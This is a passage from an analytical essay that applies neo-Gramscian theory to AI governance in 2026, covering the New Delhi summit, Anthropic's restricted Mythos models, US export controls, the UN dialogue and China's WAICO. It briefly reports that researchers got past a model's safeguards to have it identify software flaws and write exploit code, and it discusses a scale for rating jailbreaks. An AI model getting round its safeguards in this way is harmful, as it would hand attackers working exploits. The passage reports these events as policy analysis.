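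These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because the South Centre mainly asks whether developing countries' priorities reached the agenda, while Hickok and colleagues ask whether people outside governments and companies could influence decisions. India may have achieved the first without the second. As host, India controlled access to the building, so the exclusion of campaigners is poor evidence of northern power.

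### India's own interests

India pursued its own aims throughout. The Atlantic Council quotes S. Krishnan, the senior official at India's technology ministry, who called AI "probably the last opportunity" for southern countries to grow rich before they grow old. ISAS, a research institute in Singapore, interprets the talk of democratisation partly as a hedge against rules that advanced economies would write. That talk also conveyed that governance should not mean restrictive regulation. The AI Now Institute points out that India's domestic guidelines tell regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy regimes". The Indian government probably did not want heavy obligations on firms, so their absence can't simply count as a defeat by the North.

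Passive revolution describes India's position better than trasformismo, because the programme has Reliance and Adani build the data centres and so leaves India's own power structures in place. Trasformismo requires an opponent to absorb, and India had signed the Bletchley Declaration, co-chaired the Paris summit and long courted American investment. India's ambitions do not refute this reading, since Cavour, whom Gramsci associated with passive revolution, also had ambitions of his own.

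A realist can explain the same events with fewer concepts. India wanted chips and capital, and Washington wanted a large partner against China after a quarrel over India's purchases of Russian oil. Pax Silica served both aims. This account also explains why India gained more than countries that Washington needed less.

### Can both exclusion and inclusion be hegemony?

If critics treat both Bletchley's limited guest list and New Delhi's open attendance as evidence of northern power, no summit could be evidence against their theory. The three checks address only part of this objection.

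These checks make the absorption claim testable. A UN fund with substantial money and southern control, or a binding duty on OpenAI to provide computing power at cost, would have counted against it. The results were mixed, and a defender of the theory has to explain India's substantial gain. But the checks measure whether power moved and give little evidence of why it stayed where it was. Most non-binding summits leave money and ownership unchanged, whether or not a hegemonic alliance is behind them, so every rival account would also predict roughly the same poor result in New Delhi.

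The most useful evidence would be a record of the negotiations between November 2025 and February 2026, when a voluntary charter replaced the plan for shared computing hubs. If American officials or companies blocked the stronger plan and offered the charter instead, the case for absorption would be fairly good. If Indian officials dropped the plan to attract more signatures, the summit would be an example of a host government choosing broad support over a stronger agreement. The published texts do not show which happened.

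## Restricted frontier models in 2026: safety as control of access

Governments met in New Delhi in February 2026 but did not settle who may use a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release. Anthropic faced that question within two months. It had trained Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic let only selected organisations use the model, and in June the US government imposed its own restrictions.

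Access to such a model is a form of power because an organisation with it can fix flaws in its systems before attackers find them. On the neo-Gramscian account, the leading firms and states will share access with their allies first, justify the restriction as protection for everyone, and persuade those without access to accept it.

### From Project Glasswing to the export order

Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to that machine. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use the model to secure their own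 software and widely shared open-source programs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, as it reported in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells federal agencies to design a voluntary arrangement that would work as follows:

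1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Trump's order also rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence, but ten days later his administration found another way to control a release.

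Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) records that the company complied but disagreed with the order. Since it could not check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

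The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked this technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often.

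Officials relented in stages. On 26 June they let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, more than 100 according to *Слишком опасна для всех — но не для своих* (Antipov, 2026). They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations in the United States while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government.

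### Which countries had access

Anthropic's announcements are too incomplete to show who was left out. The 11 launch partners it named are all headquartered in the United States, but it did not name the other early users or the countries it added in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to identify the new participants.

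The fullest list comes from a source cited in the Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries*. The list includes 14 countries besides the United States and Britain: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It also includes NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

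| Date in 2026 | Model | Organisations known to have access, or cleared for it | Southern countries named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50, mostly American, and Britain's AI Security Institute | None |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 200, in the United States, Britain and at least 14 other countries | India |
| 12 June | Mythos 5 | None | None |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100, all American | None |
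| September | Mythos 5 | American organisations and ENISA | None |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Selected American organisations | None |

The claim that southern organisations were almost entirely left out is therefore probably right, but it rests on one incomplete list. India is the only southern country on it. Open Source For You's *India Among 15 Countries Added To Anthropic’s Mythos AI Initiative* reports that Anthropic did not disclose which Indian organisations had access. No African or Latin American country appears at any stage. Much of Europe is missing too, including Poland and Austria.

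Some benefits of the programme reached countries without access. A bank in Nairobi that runs Linux is safer once the Linux developers fix a flaw that Mythos found. But nobody in San Francisco or Seattle will scan the software that the bank's own staff wrote. To check that code, its engineers have to rely on weaker tools, such as the public Claude models that Anthropic sells.

Anthropic said it chose the June partners because a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most of them, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan each have over 200 million people, so some of their banking or telephone networks might well have qualified. But the criterion favours suppliers whose code runs in many countries, and most of those are northern. It could have produced an unequal list without anyone intending to exclude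 the South.

### A private list of defenders

Tuhu Nugraha, an Indonesian technology consultant, sets out the critical reading in *Claude Mythos and the Global South’s AI Governance Dilemma*, published in Modern Diplomacy. He argues that once a laboratory holds back a model as too dangerous, governance is about who gets early access and time to prepare. Southern governments have less warning than northern ones and little say over what counts as harm or where the thresholds lie. He writes that "a universal vocabulary can still conceal unequal authorship". This resembles Gramsci's point about universal claims, though Nugraha cites neither Gramsci nor Cox. He proposes a digital version of the Non-Aligned Movement, through which southern states would share warnings and bargain together.

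His description of the decision is accurate. Anthropic alone chose the first partners, and no foreign government had a vote. Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying the company for access, and that OpenAI was vetting users of its own models in a similar way. The American government then took part in the decision, first by invitation in the executive order and then by command. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published that command, so foreign users could not read the order that cut them off. Later in the year, Pakistan complained about gatekeeping in more general terms.

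Nugraha's argument is weaker on whether anyone had a better option in April. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, criminals would have received it on the same day as the bank in Nairobi. Withholding it entirely would have left the old flaws in place until a less careful developer caught up. An international body could have chosen the partners more fairly, but none had the staff or authority to do so. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might take over such work "in the medium term".

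### How dangerous was the model?

The case for restricting Mythos depends on whether it was much better at hacking than other models. Sceptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of tests and that no disaster followed GPT-5.5's release. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Chauvin, Barry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw in a program from exploiting it, which means writing an attack that uses the flaw to, for instance, take control of the machine.

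They found a large and real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The number of publicly recorded flaws had risen sharply, but Glasswing's members had also spent far more than usual on looking for them, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

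Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model directly and reached a compatible result. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field already improving quickly, with the clearest gains in simulated multi-step attacks. The institute later said it was unclear whether Mythos was an isolated leap or part of a faster trend.

These findings support the restriction more than the complaint about it. Mythos made a real advance in exploitation, the capability attackers gain most from. Defenders gain most from discovery and repair, where its advantage over other tools was uncertain, so organisations without access may have lost less than the publicity implied. Exploitation also helps defenders, because a working attack shows which flaws to fix first, but by June Anthropic thought the main bottleneck was checking and repairing the flaws that such models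 had already found.

Starting with a short list of organisations also lowers the chance that access falls into the wrong hands. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation independently has a one in a thousand chance of letting this happen over some period. The chance of at least one failure is then about 5 per cent with 50 organisations, about 18 per cent with 200 and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, thought the limits sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). But this risk is only a reason to limit how many organisations have access, not to prefer one in Brussels to an equally careful one in Brasília.

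The safety case for the June order was much weaker. Anthropic found that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, and a Chinese model, Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models. The order's terms were also odd if officials feared misuse in general, since an American criminal could use the same trick as a foreign one. Perhaps export law was the quickest way for officials to stop a release.

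### When coercion comes out of reserve

Until 12 June, access spread in roughly the order Cox would expect. American companies came first, then a British institute, then India and allies in Europe, Asia and the Pacific. Anthropic's main justification, securing software that everyone uses, was also universal. But in the same announcement it wrote that the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology". Excluded governments could accept the security aim as their own, but hardly the aim of maintaining that lead.

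The foreign organisations that lobbied for access to Mythos mostly asked to join the list and did not dispute Anthropic's right to draw it up. A neo-Gramscian might call this consent, but it could just as well have been dependence, because an organisation that needs the tool has to apply to whoever owns it. Consent would be easier to recognise if governments without access had told their own citizens that the restriction was justified.

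The 12 June order drew the line by nationality instead of alliance, so it treated a British evaluator, an Indian bank and a Chinese spy alike. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that it cut off cyber defenders in partner countries. Even parts of the NSA lost Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). This looks more like improvisation than an alliance protecting its common interest.

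Gramsci reserved coercion for groups that withhold consent, but America's allies had asked to take part. The June order makes more sense as discipline aimed at Anthropic, which had quarrelled with the Pentagon for months over limits on military use of its models. In March the Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. However, officials gave a security reason for the order, and *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that they promised to lift the restrictions once their concerns had been met.

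In either case, the state overrode the firm. Anthropic's valuation had just passed $900 billion and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, yet it withdrew its newest products within hours. If the leading companies write the rules, it is unclear why Anthropic could not prevent an order it considered unjustified. OpenAI quickly learned from this and, at the administration's request, limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The arrangement was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that displeased Washington.

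When Commerce ended the controls, it told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government had therefore operated the kind of licensing that the executive order disclaimed for 18 days. Here licensing stopped a market leader from selling its best product, though it can also protect established firms from new ones.

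Anthropic responded by cooperating more closely with the state. It promised officials earlier access to its models, staff to work alongside government testers and a large allocation of computing power. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it also began to draft a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it permits, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials had used such a scale in June, Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low.

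This is closer to hegemony than anything in the order. A few American companies would define what counts as a serious danger, and their government would adopt the definition. Anthropic hoped it might become "a template for effective global coordination". The company has also hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its chief global affairs officer. He led the Carnegie Endowment when it helped to shape the Bletchley summit. But other governments would still have to agree, and the events of June gave them reasons not to.

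### The allies' position

ENISA's experience shows how little an ally could count on getting access. While the EU was pressing Anthropic for access, OpenAI, through the former British chancellor George Osborne, offered the European Commission access to its own new model. The week before, Anthropic had turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Financial Times then listed ENISA among the organisations with access to Anthropic's model, but ENISA had only been offered access, and one of its officials confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*.

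The agency was finally testing Mythos 5 in September. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the delay partly to long negotiations over the scope of access and partly to the American order. The EU also had to set up secure arrangements, so Washington caused only part of the delay. Even so, control by American firms and their government explains the delay better than a northern bloc with Europe in its second rank, because such a bloc would hardly have left the EU's cybersecurity agency five months behind a group of American companies.

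Britain, the closest ally of the United States in this field, then lost early access to Anthropic's newest model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos in April. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it left the institute out of pre-release testing for the first time (ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Some observers feared a "protectionist" trend. Anthropic may have made this choice freely, which would mean that a company with no obligation to Britain could shut out a public evaluator. It may instead have been trying to satisfy Washington, in which case the American government was putting its own control above its closest partner's trust.

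Both governments' dependence was now discussed publicly. The University of Surrey white paper *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) warned that the United States had shown it could withdraw models Britain might rely on to defend its networks. The European Commission is working with ENISA on rules for structured access and on a secure testing platform, due by the end of 2026. Allies would have less need for such plans if they trusted American leadership.

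In October Anthropic let security teams apply for three levels of access to models up to Mythos 5.1. This could again extend access to more teams, including some in the South if the company accepts applicants there, but the applicants would still have no part in setting the terms.

### Pax Silica and the Chinese alternative

Washington also controls access to frontier AI through the materials and machines needed to build it. In December 2025, the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an alliance that covers chips, critical minerals and computing infrastructure. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026.

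Pax Silica fits Cox's idea of hegemony better than the June order, because governments join willingly, each expects to gain investment or secure supplies, and the alliance reaches beyond the old group of rich northern allies. But a realist would expect the same selection of partners, since Washington chooses those that have something it needs, such as minerals, factories, capital or a large market, and most southern states have had no comparable offer.

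Membership in the alliance also gave no protection in June. India had been a member for less than four months when the Commerce Department barred its citizens, and those of every other member, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Countries that help to supply the hardware had gained no right to use the models that run on it. The ban shows inequality more clearly than a summit's short guest list does. But a government that can cancel its partners' access without consulting them is, in Gramsci's sense, dominating them more than leading them.

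American control of the models themselves may not last long. In June, Andrew Strait of the AI Security Institute said that models anyone can download might be only five to seven months behind the leading ones (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). On that estimate, an open model would match Mythos Preview between September and November 2026. Neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department could withdraw a Chinese model that a ministry in Jakarta, for example, had already downloaded. Kimi K2.7 could reproduce Amazon's finding, so for simple tasks the June order was keeping foreigners from something they could already get elsewhere.

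However, a model that anyone can download is a poor substitute for early access, because attackers get it at the same time as defenders. A country outside Glasswing therefore receives the tool just when it most needs to have finished its repairs. The Chinese alternative shortens the period of American control but does little for those exposed during that period.

Governments that neither Washington nor Anthropic had courted do gain bargaining power, because a state that can turn to a Chinese model has less reason to accept American terms, and American companies have more reason to offer better ones. But scanning a country's software at scale with a powerful model takes a great deal of hardware, and the companies that make the best chips, and the machinery for producing them, are mostly in the United States and countries aligned with it. As the models spread, control over the chips is likely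 to matter more.

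## The UN dialogue and China's cooperation body: is there a counter-hegemony?

In July 2026, governments without frontier models gained two forums for discussing AI, neither run by Washington. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Nine days later, 29 states signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed and will host.

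The UN dialogue and China's cooperation body could each be the start of a counter-hegemony, but opposing the United States is not enough to make one. In Gramscian terms, its builders need their own ideas about how the world should work, institutions that put those ideas into practice, and allies who will stay when staying requires sacrifices.

### A seat for everyone in Geneva

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI reported that 118 countries, most of them southern, took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance, which included the Bletchley and Seoul declarations. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) still gave the figure as current in January 2026, although 58 states had by then signed the Paris statement. About 100 UN members have not joined the New Delhi Declaration. Camelli and de Mooij also cite a more telling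 figure from the International Telecommunication Union, that more than 150 countries have no computing hub for AI.

The advisory body had asked for a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The General Assembly created both in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Secretary-General António Guterres recommended 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as government delegates.

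The United States insisted on a recorded vote on the appointments, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, and lost it on 12 February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and about 70 members did not vote. Britain, Japan and the rest of the supposed second rank therefore left the leading state almost alone on who should advise the world about AI. That same month, the United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention the UN.

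The Dialogue's mandate is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and to help close digital divides (quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). Governments meet for two days a year and cannot negotiate a treaty there. The Geneva meeting had no power to delay a model's release, inspect a laboratory or supply chips to countries such as Senegal. The UN gave the Dialogue no new money from its regular budget. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

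Camelli and de Mooij had hoped that the first two sessions would lead to a roadmap for governments to negotiate, with annexes on testing frontier models and access to computing power. The first session produced a summary by its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, the protection of human rights and children, and international cooperation. It reports delegations from 163 countries, fewer than the 193 that Tanner and colleagues describe but far more than any of the summits attracted.

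Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, said that many states were "eager to finally have a say" (United Nations, *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Her Estonian colleague, Rein Tammsaar, wanted AI to become a global public good and hoped Geneva would be its "San Francisco moment" (ITU, 2026). He was presumably referring to the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter, but that conference, unlike the Geneva dialogue, was convened to write a treaty.

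The consultations before the Geneva meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If the leading states had persuaded other governments that frontier risk was the common interest, those governments should have ranked safety higher. But the ranking also counts against the critics' view that safety is mainly a concern of the leading states and their companies, since most groups outside government ranked it first. Neither inference is strong, because "safety" probably meant more than frontier risk to many of these groups.

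The panel's first report was closer to the southern critics' position than the second *International AI Safety Report* was, although Yoshua Bengio chaired that report and co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. It attributed the AI divide to unequal influence over the technology's development as well as unequal access. It also said that the United States accounted for roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China for 15 per cent. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

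Companies also had a prominent place in Geneva that week. A new AI for Good Global Commission, launched by the International Telecommunication Union, Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce, brings leaders of countries such as Nigeria and Togo together with executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. This arrangement fits Cox's account of hegemony. The UN gave states without frontier models a hearing, but it remains a forum for rival projects and has no clear project of its own.

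### What China offered

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO and a 13-point plan for AI governance in July 2025 (Carnegie, 2026). Its founders included 12 Asian and 10 African states, along with Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela in Latin America and Russia, Serbia and Belarus in Europe (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar were among the Asian founders, but India did not join (Starr, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*, 2026). Eight more states, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July (full list in Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

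Membership had reached 38 by August, and Xinhua reported the same number on 9 November, so growth seems to have stalled after the first month. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. On 18 November, Russia published its government's decision to accept it, as the Russian state agency Sputnik reported.

At least 13 of WAICO's members are African, compared with 12 African signatories of the New Delhi Declaration. Participants in the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained that WAICO had few African participants, which seems inconsistent with its list of signatories. They were right that no Western country had joined. WAICO's founders include Pakistan, which did not sign the New Delhi Declaration, and Brazil, whose president signed it reluctantly.

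In his Shanghai speech (Xi 2026, *Full text*), Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on training programmes and seminars over five years, an average of 1,000 a year among them all. He said China would also set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and ASEAN, and help 30 countries use its AI system for weather warnings. He did not offer computing power, a fund or a vote on what Chinese companies release.

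Chinese companies have given other countries something more useful, open models that Beijing cannot withdraw once they are downloaded. Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's Gemma family during 2026, according to TNW's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*. The supply of these models meets the resources test that most southern states failed in New Delhi, though WAICO played no part in it. That supply could shrink, since media reports suggest that Beijing may restrict access to some models, as Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum*.

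Xi accepted that frontier risk was real, whereas the hosts in Paris had dismissed it. He wanted laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI "always under human control", and constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati believes this was the first time he had publicly raised loss of control as a danger of AI in particular. She is unsure that he meant what Western safety researchers mean, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control or a preference for domestic technology. Xi also said that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which sounds like a reference to American export controls. He was rejecting the kind of remedy Washington had used in June.

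Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, in the same forum, explains the timing. Officials in Beijing treated dangers in the models themselves as remote while Chinese models lagged, and paid more attention as those models approached the frontier. This is roughly what we would expect if governments were responding to a real danger, since officials learn most about a model when their own companies build it. Tanner and colleagues also report that the risk categories of the international safety reports now appear in Chinese AI law. So the experts' vocabulary has spread to America's main rival, which American leadership can hardly explain. Lu also points to a more self-interested motive, China's desire to reassure foreign customers.

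### A bid for hegemony

On paper, China meets the test for a counter-hegemony better than the UN does, because it has a set of ideas about sovereignty and development, a new institution (WAICO) and 37 partners. But Cox expected counter-hegemony to come from groups that the existing order keeps down. By the UN panel's figures, China has more of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers than all other countries combined, excluding the United States. It also has leading firms that want foreign users. Cox's five features of a hegemonic organisation, which also apply to the northern summits, fit WAICO fairly well.

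| Cox's feature | Signs of it in WAICO | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that help the order expand | Members want wider access to AI, and Chinese models are the cheapest supply | Any actual rules |
| Product of the order | China proposed it, hosts it and ratified first | Evidence of who wrote the agreement's main terms |
| Legitimation of norms | Chinese officials present digital sovereignty as a right of every state | Members that defend Chinese norms as their own |
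| Co-optation of elites | Training for officials and specialists | Evidence of what the trainees do afterwards |
| Absorption of opposing ideas | Xi warns against "new historical injustice", a southern complaint | A southern movement that drops its demands in return |

For now, the right-hand column matters more than the middle one. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that WAICO was still settling its leadership in August. Without leaders or rules, the organisation is not leading anyone, so it is better described as a bid for hegemony than as hegemony.

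Outside specialists mostly agree that it serves China, but disagree about how. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, sees it as a way to get the South to adopt Chinese technology. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová calls WAICO a container for projects that China already ran with individual countries, and thinks it may give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing in the same publication, doubts that the strategy is profitable. A company that gives its model away cannot charge much for it, so Chinese firms may lead in capability but earn too little to keep competing.

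These commentators all write for Western organisations, and Cox's maxim applies to them as much as to their Chinese counterparts, who describe the same events as a correction. CISS (2026), a Tsinghua University centre, credits WAICO with strengthening the South's representation and voice. Chinese critics of American chip controls speak of "technological hegemony" (PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*), though in Cox's terms they are describing domination.

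Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) make the fullest Chinese-led case for a governance system centred on the UN in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report for the World Internet Conference. They argue that the risks of AI cross borders, that no country can contain them alone, and that export controls have failed to stop the technology from spreading while leaving less room for cooperation.

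Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of the two leaders of that work, also advised his colleagues after Paris to concentrate on security risks. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax supplied contributors. A critic who calls Western safety researchers organic intellectuals because companies review their drafts should use the same term here. Ó hÉigeartaigh's involvement also suggests that some experts are trying to keep two rivals talking, as an epistemic community would.

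Xiong, whose article praised China for disciplining its own technology companies, might reply that a state able to do this can help other states do the same. That is possible, and a WAICO rule that bound Chinese firms abroad would be good evidence for it, but nothing Xi announced in Shanghai would bind them.

### Whose sovereignty?

In a position paper that TNW quotes, China's government asks countries to "respect each other's digital sovereignty" and to let each state choose its own technological path. Asmolov (2026), in *Guest Blog*, thinks the idea of sovereignty has a less benign history. He studies Russian writing on AI and finds three recurring stories: AI is a tool of world domination, Western AI threatens other cultures, and AI makes the state more efficient.

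Asmolov explains their influence with "reflexive control", an idea from Soviet strategy. A government using it shapes how others see the future, so that they choose the policy it wants for what seem to be their own reasons. If officials elsewhere come to see AI as a weapon in foreign hands, rules built around state control will seem like common sense, even in a democracy. This resembles Gramsci's account of consent, except that the influence comes from a state that is not a leader in the technology.

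He studies Russia, so his account can't show what China is doing, although Xi's plea for the "uniqueness of cultures" overlaps with the second story. Governments also have many reasons of their own to want sovereignty. European officials have used the word for years to mean control over infrastructure and data. After the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June, officials in Delhi or London could see the risks of dependence without hearing about them from Moscow.

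But Asmolov is right that the word can hide what a government wants. Brazil might want independence from American companies and Iran might want to censor its citizens, yet both can sign an agreement that respects every state's chosen path. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS discussion, expects WAICO's training and standards to spread the meaning that allows censorship. A Gramscian ought to take this seriously, because a government's independence from Washington may not help the people it rules.

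### A programme without a state

The clearest alternative to both powers came from civil society. Three days before the Geneva meeting, two southern-focused networks published a statement that blames American and Chinese corporations together for a "neocolonial" pattern of development. It appears in APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global* (2026). The networks want governments to:

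1. End the extraction of cheap labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI.
2. Apply "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate diplomacy under which richer countries that did more to cause a problem carry more of the burden.
3. Hold companies to account throughout the data and AI supply chain.
4. Write data rules that produce a fairer distribution between countries.
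5. Invest in computing power that is a global public resource.

Several of these demands would take money or control away from the leading firms, and nothing in Xi's offer would. As ideas, they are much closer to a counter-hegemony than WAICO is. The networks do less well on the other two parts of the test. They can lobby the UN but cannot vote there, and they need governments to adopt a programme that many of those governments' own business allies would dislike. That opposition would be domestic, which supports Cox's view that building a counter-hegemony would have to begin inside national societies.

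The Geneva co-chairs recorded the need for more "capacity and infrastructure", which sounds like the demand for public computing power without public ownership. Absorption usually begins when a demand is softened like this, but it is too early to say more because there is no sign that the networks have accepted the milder version.

The five headings of their programme also omit catastrophic misuse and loss of control, although a cyberattack using a model like Mythos could do great damage in a country with few security engineers. If southern campaigners leave those risks to Washington and Beijing, they will have no influence over the reason both governments give for controlling the technology.

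### A menu of patrons

Emrys Schoemaker, who works on digital governance at the Geneva Graduate Institute, doubts that more forums give poorer states more freedom. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), he counts four models of governance on offer in July: the UN Dialogue, WAICO, Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body and Pax Silica, the last two of which he thinks broadly align. A poorer state that joins any of them helps to legitimate it. Europe has some bargaining power because of its large market and ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking machines. A state without such assets faces a choice to "accept this patron or that one", and the narrow range of options makes it seem that it can do nothing else. Schoemaker would prefer such states to cooperate regionally and pool their resources.

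American officials have given him some support. The State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed its statement on AI opportunity, warning them against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". TNW notes that the draft did not name China and, as of August, had not been sent.

Not all governments have accepted the choice, however. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Competition between patrons may also improve the terms they offer, as a realist would predict. Washington offered weaker states little at Bletchley, but by 2026 it was promising export finance and Beijing was promising training. Schoemaker's description also fits the UN poorly, because the UN has no chips or models to offer as a patron.

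His argument is strongest on what the four arrangements leave out. A small state can join all of them and still have no say over the release of an American or Chinese model. Regional pooling could help if it gave a group of states enough customers or minerals to bargain with. But it will be slow, and the larger members of any region have the most to gain from making their own deals.

### What is left of "northern"?

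China's bid makes it hard to describe control of frontier AI as "northern". If China belongs to the South, as its government maintains, then a southern state and its companies hold the second-largest share of the world's AI computing power. If it does not, "northern" means little more than having frontier models, which would make most of Europe southern. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks Beijing's claim to be part of the developing world is increasingly strained.

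The alliances don't follow the north-south division either. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and El Salvador joined Pax Silica in June, El Salvador less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN meeting that was supposed to give excluded countries a voice. Serbia and Russia are in WAICO. In 2023 the United States, Britain and their allies set most of the terms at Bletchley, and "northern" was a fair name for them. By late 2026 the sharper division separated the two countries with the models and the computing power, the United States and China, from nearly everyone else, and each of the two had partners in both hemispheres.

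## The call to control frontier models in late 2026: who wants frontier risk governed

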